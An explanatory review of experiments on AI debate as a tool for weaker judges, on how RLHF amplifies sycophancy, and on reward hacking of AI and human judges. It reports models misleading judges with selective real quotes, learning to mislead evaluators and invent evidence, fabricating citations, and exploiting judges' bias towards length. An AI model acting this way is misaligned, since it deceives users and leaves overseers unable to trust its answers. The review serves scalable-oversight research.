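In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. They chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but that fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds with the story had got right. For each question, the judge saw the right answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had found most tempting. The advisers were AI models that could read the whole story, while the judge, a person or another AI model, could not see it.

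In the consultancy, which followed the standard format, the consultant made its case in up to 300 words, responded to a question, and repeated this until it had written three arguments. Either the human judge asked the questions, or an AI model asked them and the judge read the finished transcript. The judge then said how likely each answer was to be right.

In the debate, two copies of the same model each defended one of the two answers over three rounds, in arguments of up to 150 words. They wrote at the same time, so neither could see the other's argument until the next round. The researchers advised them to set out their case in the first round, criticise the opponent's in the second and reply to criticism in the third.

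These limits capped the advisers' arguments at 900 words in total in either format, so debate couldn't do better just by giving judges more to read. But a misleading adviser had up to 900 words in a consultancy and only 450 in a debate, so part of any benefit from debate could come from halving the maximum length of the misleading case, as well as from the opponent's replies.

Advisers could quote the story by putting a passage between special tags. Software then looked for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Human judges saw matching quotes highlighted in green and the rest in yellow, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. In one draft argument about whether a narrator admired another character, a debater quoted the narrator's remark "I draw the line at getting bilked myself". The software could confirm that this sentence was in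 the story, but not whether the narrator changed his mind later.

Exact matching doesn't prevent misleading excerpts either. If a character says "I never thought he was a thief", the words "he was a thief" would pass as a verified quote. Only the word limit restricted the number of quotes, and the researchers instructed debaters to keep introducing new ones.

### From no benefit to ten percentage points

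In the earliest experiments of this kind, Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried debates of one and then two turns on questions from the same reading test, and judges became no more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) then hid the text from the judges and used skilled human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The researchers found no benefit when AI models did the debating.

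A year later, Khan and colleagues did find an advantage for debate over consultancy, using AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions.

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive. The model wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument, and a second model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most convincing one. As consultants became more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. In debates, debaters improved more at defending right answers, and judges became more accurate. This is the best evidence in debate's favour, since developers will probably keep making AI systems more persuasive. But the researchers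 selected arguments from existing models and didn't train any debaters to win, a limitation that a later section discusses.

Human judges also knew fairly well when a debate had settled the question. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

### Why judges still chose the wrong answer

Human judges in the final experiment gave 953 verdicts, of which 161 were wrong. The researchers read the transcripts of all 161, along with the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. The table shows how often each main cause appeared. A verdict could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

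| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get a wrong consultant to reveal key evidence | 74% | n/a |
| The adviser with the right answer chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| The debater with the right answer didn't reply properly to the opponent | n/a | 26% |
| The right answer was hard to show with quotes | 5% | 26% |
| The judge misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
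| The judge went along with a wrong consultant despite no plausible evidence | 14% | n/a |

Consultants arguing for the wrong answer usually quoted the story accurately but selectively, picking passages that seemed to support their answer and avoiding those that would have disproved it. When judges asked for contrary evidence, they often got none, and they couldn't tell whether an honest consultant had none to give or a dishonest one was hiding it. Verifying quotes doesn't solve this problem, because these consultants, like the clever arguer in the first section, can mislead with genuine quotes.

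In a debate, the opponent can quote passages that a misleading case leaves out, so how well the judge is protected depends on how well the opponent searches the source. The most common failure was that the debater with the right answer didn't quote a sentence from the story that clearly proved that answer or disproved the other side's claim. Some debaters also repeated old quotes when they could have offered new ones.

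Quotes still helped AI judges, who were more accurate when they saw only the quotes than when they saw both quotes and arguments. They were least accurate with arguments alone, because advisers with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. Human judges seem to have relied on quotes as well. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they mostly used quotes to decide.

With the researchers' first instructions, an AI judge accepted unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. It began to discount them only after the researchers explained the verification system in more detail and told it to consider whether each quote was verified. An "unverified" label therefore protects a judge only if the judge acts on it. Khan and colleagues expect debate to fail without verifiable evidence, since the side with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge would have no way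 to find out.

In an early experiment, human judges read debates with arguments of either 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words. When judges read a debate as a finished transcript, their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all the main human experiments, including this one, so tripling the length of the arguments didn't do much harm. However, both debaters always had the same length limit, so the experiments didn't test what happens when the side with the wrong answer writes more.

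### When the judge can see the evidence

In the story experiments, debate may have helped mainly by showing judges passages they couldn't otherwise read. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges that could see the whole problem but were weaker than the models advising them. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text and images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the story experiments, and judges weren't consistently more accurate with a debate than on their own.

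Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works in this setting. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers software can check. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second model, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. No model had to defend an answer the experimenters knew was wrong, which makes the comparison fairer than one with a standard consultancy.

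In three of the five pairs of advisers and judges they tested, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right solutions as before. Consultancy had made judges more willing to agree with the proposer in general, much as explanations made people agree with both right and wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In debate, the critic gave judges a concrete reason to disagree, such as an input for which the program fails.

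On the programming problems, a second independent consultant didn't close the gap between consultancy and debate, and removing all the speeches after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. Judges got almost all of the benefit from one independent check of the answer. This counts against the idea that judges need to read more before they decide, at least for AI judges and problems they can check.

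Debate had no effect in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Judges in these pairs also checked less. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and found that the judge gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 82% of them after a full consultancy, but in only 31% after a full debate, when it tended to summarise what the critic had said. Since the weak critics and the drop in checking occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which mattered more. With only five pairs, the explanation is still a hypothesis.

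A critic can make a judge less careful, because the judge may rely on the disagreement between proposer and critic instead of looking at the evidence.

### Claims that people already have opinions about

Judges in the story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people often do have such a reason. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims were true. The researchers gave the advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o, relevant sources and told them to cite these in their arguments. This makes the experiment closer than the others to an ordinary AI answer with references.

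Judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it. With a consultancy, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. This small overall change is the result of two large changes that mostly cancel out. The paper reports results separately for consultants who agreed with the judge's first opinion and those who disagreed, and combining these results gives the following figures.

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
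|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

Consultants were about as persuasive when they argued for the wrong answer as when they argued for the right one. They lowered judges' accuracy by about 24 percentage points when they were wrong and raised it by 22 when they were right. Judges chose the wrong answer 63% of the time after hearing from a consultant who was wrong, compared with 30% after a debate.

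Holding mainstream views about COVID-19 did not protect judges. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges with mainstream views ended up with the wrong answer in 71% of sessions, compared with 53% for sceptics. Someone can be broadly right about COVID-19 and still not know whether a particular claim about cloth masks is true.

Debate protects people from a misleading consultant, but it also leaves them less accurate than they would be with a consultant who is right. They were right 84% of the time with such a consultant and only 70% of the time after a debate, since every debate also includes a case for the wrong answer. If the figures in the table held for any mix of right and wrong consultants, a single consultant would produce more accurate verdicts than a debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. Consultants in these experiments are right only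 half the time, which favors debate. Even when the adviser is usually right, someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers, as the warfarin patient should, might choose debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report a similar pattern with less familiar topics. They asked 507 people in five conditions about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. The questions had no hidden text. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5 in turns of at most 100 words, and chose again.

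Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Some of the gain after debate may be a return to the average, because the debate group started ten points lower, and people who start below 50% on a question with two answers would improve even if they changed their minds at random. The percentages correspond to about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in final accuracy is wide, from about −6 to 24 percentage points.

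Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it, and their accuracy started close to 50%. It rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so a return to the average probably doesn't account for the whole benefit.

| Experiment | Judges | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
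| Julian Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 49% | 58% |

In all four experiments with human judges, accuracy was nine or ten percentage points higher after a debate than after a consultancy, even though the questions were very different. However, the difference in the last experiment is uncertain, and the result might not hold with consultants who are usually right.

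AI judges were less consistent. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Many AI judges probably knew the relevant facts from their training, so the side with the right answer could tell them little that was new, while the other side could still mislead them.

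### Panels of judges

A group of judges might resist a misleading case that fools them individually. Carro and colleagues tested this with groups of people who had read a debate. The accuracy of the groups' majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for any human format in the paper.

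The researchers calculated these votes afterwards from individual answers, so they didn't observe real groups voting. Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than from combining judges, since combined judges gained 19 percentage points and single judges gained 16 in the main debate condition.

Discussing the debate didn't make people more accurate. In groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, 63.0% were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. Replacing the other people with two AI models didn't significantly help either.

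For AI panels, the mix of models mattered more than the number of judges. Panels of seven were no more accurate overall than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that combined different models. In panels of copies of one model, judges tended to adopt the majority view whether or not it was right, and forcing them to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the gain may not come from mixing models. If a long list of references misleads every copy of a model in the same way, adding copies won't correct the mistake.

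### Making one side's case bigger

In all these experiments, the two debaters worked under the same limits. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave one side an advantage. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had AI models debate who was guilty. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

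- Anchoring: the side kept returning to one early point.
- Jargon: it described ordinary facts in technical or legal language.
- Fallacies: it used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Verbosity: it made a longer case.

They used the crossed design described in the first section, applying each change to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others. The final set had 68 debates, four of them unaltered. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

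Overall, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough for that side to win about 59% of otherwise even debates instead of 50%. Because the change could help either side, judges were about 17 points more likely to name the culprit when the culprit's accuser had the advantage than when the innocent suspect's accuser did.

Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but its interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3. The researchers planned for only about 80 people to read a verbose debate, too few to measure an effect of this size well. The effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and clearly not significant after correcting for the four changes tested (p = 0.209). Given the uncertainty, the four effects were so similar that there is no reason to think verbosity worked better than jargon or fallacies.

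The verbose side gave a second reason for its accusation, with facts from the story and an explanation of why they mattered, and a second reason to doubt the opponent's accusation. This lengthened its main argument from three sentences to five and its rebuttal from five to seven. In a story about a stolen necklace, for example, the second reason for suspecting an innocent colonel was that his baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

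The change gave the judge more claims and more apparent support, so it was closer to evidential volume than plain padding would have been. It is also harder to call the judges' response a mistake, because large pockets are a real, if weak, reason for suspicion. A judge who sees two reasons on one side and one on the other doesn't know that the experimenters had prepared a second reason for both suspects. Knowing this would reduce the likelihood ratio of the extra reason to about 1, as with the advocate who can find five favourable items for either answer.

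The researchers also selected debates that were likely to show an effect. They showed each altered debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed away from it. Otherwise they generated the debate again. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from changes that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Typical jargon or extra length might have less effect, although training a system on judges' approval would select for persuasive changes in a similar way.

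Some judges may have resisted the changes. After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had argued in a biased way. The 88 who correctly identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others (p = 0.014). Since 48% is close to an even split, those who noticed the change seem to have discounted it by about the right amount.

But judges answered the questions after giving their verdicts, so those who had decided against a side for other reasons may have been more inclined to call it biased. That alone could produce the difference. Even if noticing did help, only 30% of those who read an altered debate identified the right side, and only 11% identified the type of change.

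What judges focused on may matter more. Of the 242 participants who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence named the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on motive, opportunity or other things. This too is only a correlation, and physical clues may just happen to have pointed to the culprit in these four stories.

### What an opponent can do about volume

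The most important limitation of the verbosity result for this question is that Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments but left the other side's unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal had been written for the shorter case, so it did not answer the additional reason. The experiment shows that extra material can sway judges in a debate when it goes unanswered, but not whether a good answer would have cancelled the effect.

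Khan and colleagues let opponents reply to longer arguments in a tournament between AI debaters with targets of 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Debaters with longer targets won more often. The researchers concluded that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, favoured longer arguments even over shorter, more truthful ones. Longer arguments can also contain more quotes and better explanations, so the tournament doesn't isolate the effect of length. None of these experiments included the same test with human judges.

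An opponent should do best against a large case when all its papers share one flaw. In a debate about the warfarin question, the opponent could answer all twenty ibuprofen papers in one sentence by pointing out that none of the participants was taking a blood thinner. Adding another paper with the same flaw wouldn't help the other side. The patient wouldn't need to read the papers to see why the flaw matters, and an opponent with access to them could quote the passage that excludes patients on blood thinners.

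A case with many different flaws is harder to answer. Suppose it takes 15 words to make a claim and 45 to show what is wrong with it. Under Khan and colleagues' 150-word limit, one debater could make ten claims, and the opponent could answer only three, with almost no room left for a case of its own. The judge would then have to decide how much weight to give the seven unanswered claims. An equal word limit stops one side from writing more than the other, but refuting a claim can still take more words than making it. A later section discusses a related difficulty, an argument so long and complicated that even an honest opponent can't find the flaw.

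The opponent also has to find the decisive evidence, and the judge has to use it. AI debaters with the right answer often missed the best quote in a 5,000-word story, and they would have far more to search in a medical literature of thousands of papers. Judges who only summarised what the critic said gained nothing from it, and neither would a patient who only counted each side's references.

We don't yet know how much the size of a reference list matters in a debate. Rahman and colleagues' debaters cited sources and Khan and colleagues' debaters quoted theirs, but none of these experiments varied the number of citations on one side while keeping the arguments the same.

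## Does training on human approval reward convincing but wrong answers?

A judge who falls for a large but misleading case makes one bad ruling, but a model trained on thousands of such rulings may learn to produce more cases of the same kind. If raters slightly favour heavily cited answers, the reward model can learn the same preference, and training can then lead the model to cite heavily in answers that no rater will see.

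### How a slight preference grows

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how it can magnify a bias in the raters. Their subject is agreement with a user's false beliefs, but their analysis of the training step covers any behaviour that the reward favours. In an idealised version, training changes the probability of each possible answer like this:

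new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards.

If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. On Search Arena, the answer with more citations would win about 55% of otherwise even contests, which gives odds of 1.22 and a difference in reward of 0.2. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are heavily cited before training and are no better or worse than the rest. With the same 55% preference, their share rises to 23% if β is 1, to 41% if β is 5 and to 65% if β is 10.

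Training doesn't always increase the bias. It can't amplify heavy citation in a model that never cited heavily beforehand. Strong dislikes can also outweigh mild preferences, because the effect of light training depends on the average log-odds. If raters choose the padded answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the padding is obvious, the average is slightly negative and light training would reduce padding.

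### When citations pay better than a correction

The two answers to the warfarin patient show how a reward can favour the wrong one. Suppose the reward is a correctness score plus 0.02 per citation. If the scorer always knows which answer is right, the correct answer with one citation gets 1.02 and the wrong answer with twenty gets 0.40.

Now suppose the score for correctness comes from non-expert judges who accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The correct answer then averages 0.72 and the wrong one 0.80, so training shifts the model towards the wrong answer.

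For a model that has written a wrong answer, adding weak citations pays better than trying to correct it when

citations added × bonus per citation > chance that the correction succeeds × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

With these judges, a correction that is sure to succeed raises the model's expected reward by 0.30, and sixteen more citations raise it by 0.32. If the model has only a one-in-five chance of finding the right answer, trying to find it raises the expected reward by 0.06, while four more citations raise it by 0.08. On harder questions, corrections are less likely to succeed and judges are less likely to notice errors, but irrelevant references are just as easy to add.

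The bonus for citations doesn't remove the reward for being right, and a model that can both correct its answer and add citations gains most by doing both. The bonus does the most damage when the model can't find the right answer or the judge can't recognise it.

A developer can avoid rewarding irrelevant references. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward for research answers in which an AI judge rates whether the cited passages support each claim fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). A claim that needs a citation but has none also scores 0. Adding irrelevant passages wouldn't raise these ratings if the judge assessed the passages correctly. But the advice to the patient would still be wrong even if the ibuprofen trials fully supported the claim that ibuprofen relieved their participants' pain.

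### Early evidence on approval and correctness

The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared answers that corrected the misconception to a persuasive answer that agreed with it.

The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still ranked the sycophantic answer first 45% of the time.

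The 95% figure may partly reflect volume. The bare corrections were single sentences such as "That seems wrong to me", while the sycophantic answers were paragraphs of argument. A reward model that just penalized very short answers would have given many of the same results. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, although the researchers chose each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 drafts and don't describe doing the same for the corrections.

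Crowd-workers also compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections without looking anything up, and five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the corrections, but less often when the misconception was harder. The paper plots their choices but doesn't give the percentages in its text. The raters were not the users who had expressed the misconceptions, so flattery probably doesn't explain their mistakes. Some may have shared the misconception or found the wrong answer more convincing.

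Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of many drafts reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but other kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training on human approval affected people's ability to judge a model's answers. They trained small models to answer reading questions and write programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

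| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot comparison site | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate after training, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. The false positive rate rose by 18.3 percentage points on programming and by 24.1 points on reading questions with the first reward. In that reading condition, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than guessing between the two options.

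Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The training method alone doesn't explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

In the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found it more convincing afterwards. The models also selected real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked them against the text.

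These observations come from reading examples, so they suggest only that the trained models' evidence was more convincing, not that the models offered more of it. The programming result doesn't concern citations or claims. The reward in that experiment came from simple tests chosen to resemble evaluators' usual checks.

### Sycophancy in newer models

More recent work by Shapira and colleagues partly confirms this. For each of many prompts, they gave public reward models 64 answers that agreed with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. The answers that agreed earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of drafts made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as their theory predicts.

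The behaviour can start before a model trains on anyone's preferences. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, rarely gave up a stated answer when the user objected. Every version with further training gave up its answer at least sometimes. For many models, that further training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Optimising for approval may therefore strengthen a habit the model had already learned from those examples.

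*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to the question of volume. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also more often made unverified claims and used true statements to mislead. Unverified claims add to claim density, but this result doesn't show whether answers with more of them earned higher ratings.

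### Does training add citations?

The studies discussed so far show that a more persuasive answer isn't always more correct. They don't show that training increases the volume of evidence, because none of them counted the citations or claims in an answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* did count citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to capture.

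The experiment put 900 questions to three families of open models, with four versions of each prompt. The table shows the average number of citations per answer after each stage of training. In the preference stage, the model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

| Model family | Base model | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
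| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

The largest increase in citations came from imitating examples, before any preference training. Preference training then added about half a citation per answer, an increase of 53% to 75%. The feedback loop would produce this second increase if the preferred answers in the training pairs had more citations. But the experiment didn't vary those pairs, so it can't show that a preference for citations was the cause.

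Many of the added citations were false. On questions about obscure but real publications and court cases, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final models.

The prompt also affected how often models fabricated citations. Among models with any training beyond the base stage, 34% of answers contained a fabricated citation when the prompt was neutral, 45% when it asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, and 74% when it asked for citations. The three original base models fabricated fewer citations when asked for them, but a fourth, added later, fabricated more.

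A model that has simply learned to follow instructions could also supply sources on request when it can't recall any. The paper's answer to its title question is "possibly, but not proven". To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the number of invented citations changed too.

The paper also reports a test of an artificial evaluator that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed. It preferred the final OLMo model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs, mainly because the final model cited more. A judge who counted references would therefore reward the final model. The test doesn't show that real raters or developers' reward models behave this way.

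### Training against an opponent

An opponent could weaken the feedback loop by reducing the reward for empty evidence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate copies of itself about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of each story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in the answer it defended. For comparison, they also trained consultants, models that tried to persuade the same judge without an opponent.

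After debate training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions. Consultancy training did not clearly improve the judge's accuracy, but by the end the judge sided with the consultant 50% of the time, up from 36% at the start.

After training, debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words, while consultants' contained 70% fewer, though the drop was barely significant. The consultants became more persuasive while apparently quoting less, so training on a judge's approval doesn't always increase the volume of evidence. In debates, more quotation was associated with better judgments, but the researchers didn't vary the amount of quotation separately, so they can't say whether it caused the improvement.

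Most of the benefit of debate came from seeing the evidence for both answers, and rebuttals seem to have mattered little. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time after one consultancy, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's case, and 77% after a debate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. RLAIF trains a model on the approval of an AI judge instead of human raters. Here the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model than the solver. In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong and received whatever share of the reward the solver didn't.

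Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. Debate raised peak accuracy by only about two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the steadier accuracy more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training there.

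Adding an opponent didn't remove the problem of volume. In early runs without word limits, the critic's messages grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, which the researchers attribute to the judge's bias towards long text. This is the most direct evidence here that training can teach a model to exploit a judge's response to volume. However, the researchers give no figures for these runs, and longer critiques may have raised more objections, so length alone may not explain the critic's success.

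Limits of up to 150 words on each critique kept the training stable but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak.

Another of their results is relevant to how developers collect ratings. When the judge saw two solutions side by side, without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The experiment doesn't show whether human raters are as easy to exploit.

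### A better judge or a smaller gap?

Kenton and colleagues argue that the problem is worst when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether this gap in ability matters or only the quality of the judge. Wang trained two very small models on school mathematics in 12 pairings with AI judges, none of which saw the correct answers.

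The table shows results for the larger of the two models (1.5 billion parameters) with three judges from one family. Judge quality is how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones before training. It is on the same scale as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where guessing scores 0.50.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Judge quality | Answers accepted, before and after | Model's accuracy, before and after |
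|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

All three judges accepted more of the model's answers after training, but the model did not become more accurate with any of them. Its accuracy rose by 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead, so it was capable of improving. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with that reward, so the judges alone don't explain its lack of progress.

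Across the 12 pairings, better judges tended to accept fewer additional wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size did not reliably predict quality, as judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families varied widely in how many wrong answers they came to accept.

Two comparisons planned in advance count against the idea that the gap between judge and model determines how soon the judge starts accepting many more wrong answers. In both, the judge with the larger lead over its model reached that point sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of judge quality. Only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and the two were about equally good at the problems. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges who are clearly weaker than the model, which is the situation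 that worries Kenton and colleagues.

It also doesn't show an effect of volume. Wang reports answer lengths for only one pairing, in which the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens (words or parts of words) and the other answers averaged 183. The wrong answers that fooled the judge were fluent solutions that contained a mistake, so correcting for a preference for length would have done little to stop this judge from accepting them.

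## Are AI judges swayed by references and length?

In several of these training experiments, and in many of the debate experiments, an AI model judged in place of a human. AI judges are much faster and cheaper than people. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) spent about $25 on AI services for an experiment in which a small model judged five versions of the answers to a 500-question test.

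If AI judges respond to references and length as people do, experiments on AI judges can show how people would behave. If they respond differently, a protocol that protects one kind of judge may not protect the other.

### Counting changed verdicts

To measure the effect of references, a researcher asks the judge which of two answers is better, then adds a fake reference to one answer without changing its content and asks again. The same method can measure the effect of padding.

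A changed verdict doesn't prove that the addition mattered, because AI models choose their words partly at random and sometimes reverse themselves when nothing has changed. The researcher therefore also needs to repeat the original comparison and subtract:

effect of the addition = share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repeat − share that stay the same after the addition

If a judge repeats its verdict 90% of the time when nothing changes and 75% of the time after material is added, the added material lowers its consistency by about 15 percentage points.

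Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, tested people and AI models on the same answers with fake references and rich formatting, and found that fake references could make the AI models' judgments less accurate. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, used a similar method to test six AI judges for 12 possible biases. To test the effect of references, they took 150 pairs of answers and had GPT-4-Turbo invent a book, a web address or a famous person's quotation to insert. The table shows the average result for the three kinds of reference.

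| AI judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after a fake reference | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

With 150 pairs, a difference of less than about seven points could easily be chance, so the effect is clear for the first three judges and borderline for GLM-4. GPT-4-Turbo changed about 15% of its verdicts after a fake reference was added, but it changed almost as many on the plain repeat, when nothing had been added, so the reference may explain few of those changes.

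Fake web addresses affected every judge less than fake books and quotations did. GLM-4, for example, kept its verdict 86.6% of the time after a fake web address was added and 75.8% after a fake quotation. A quotation also adds words that seem to support the answer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of citing a source.

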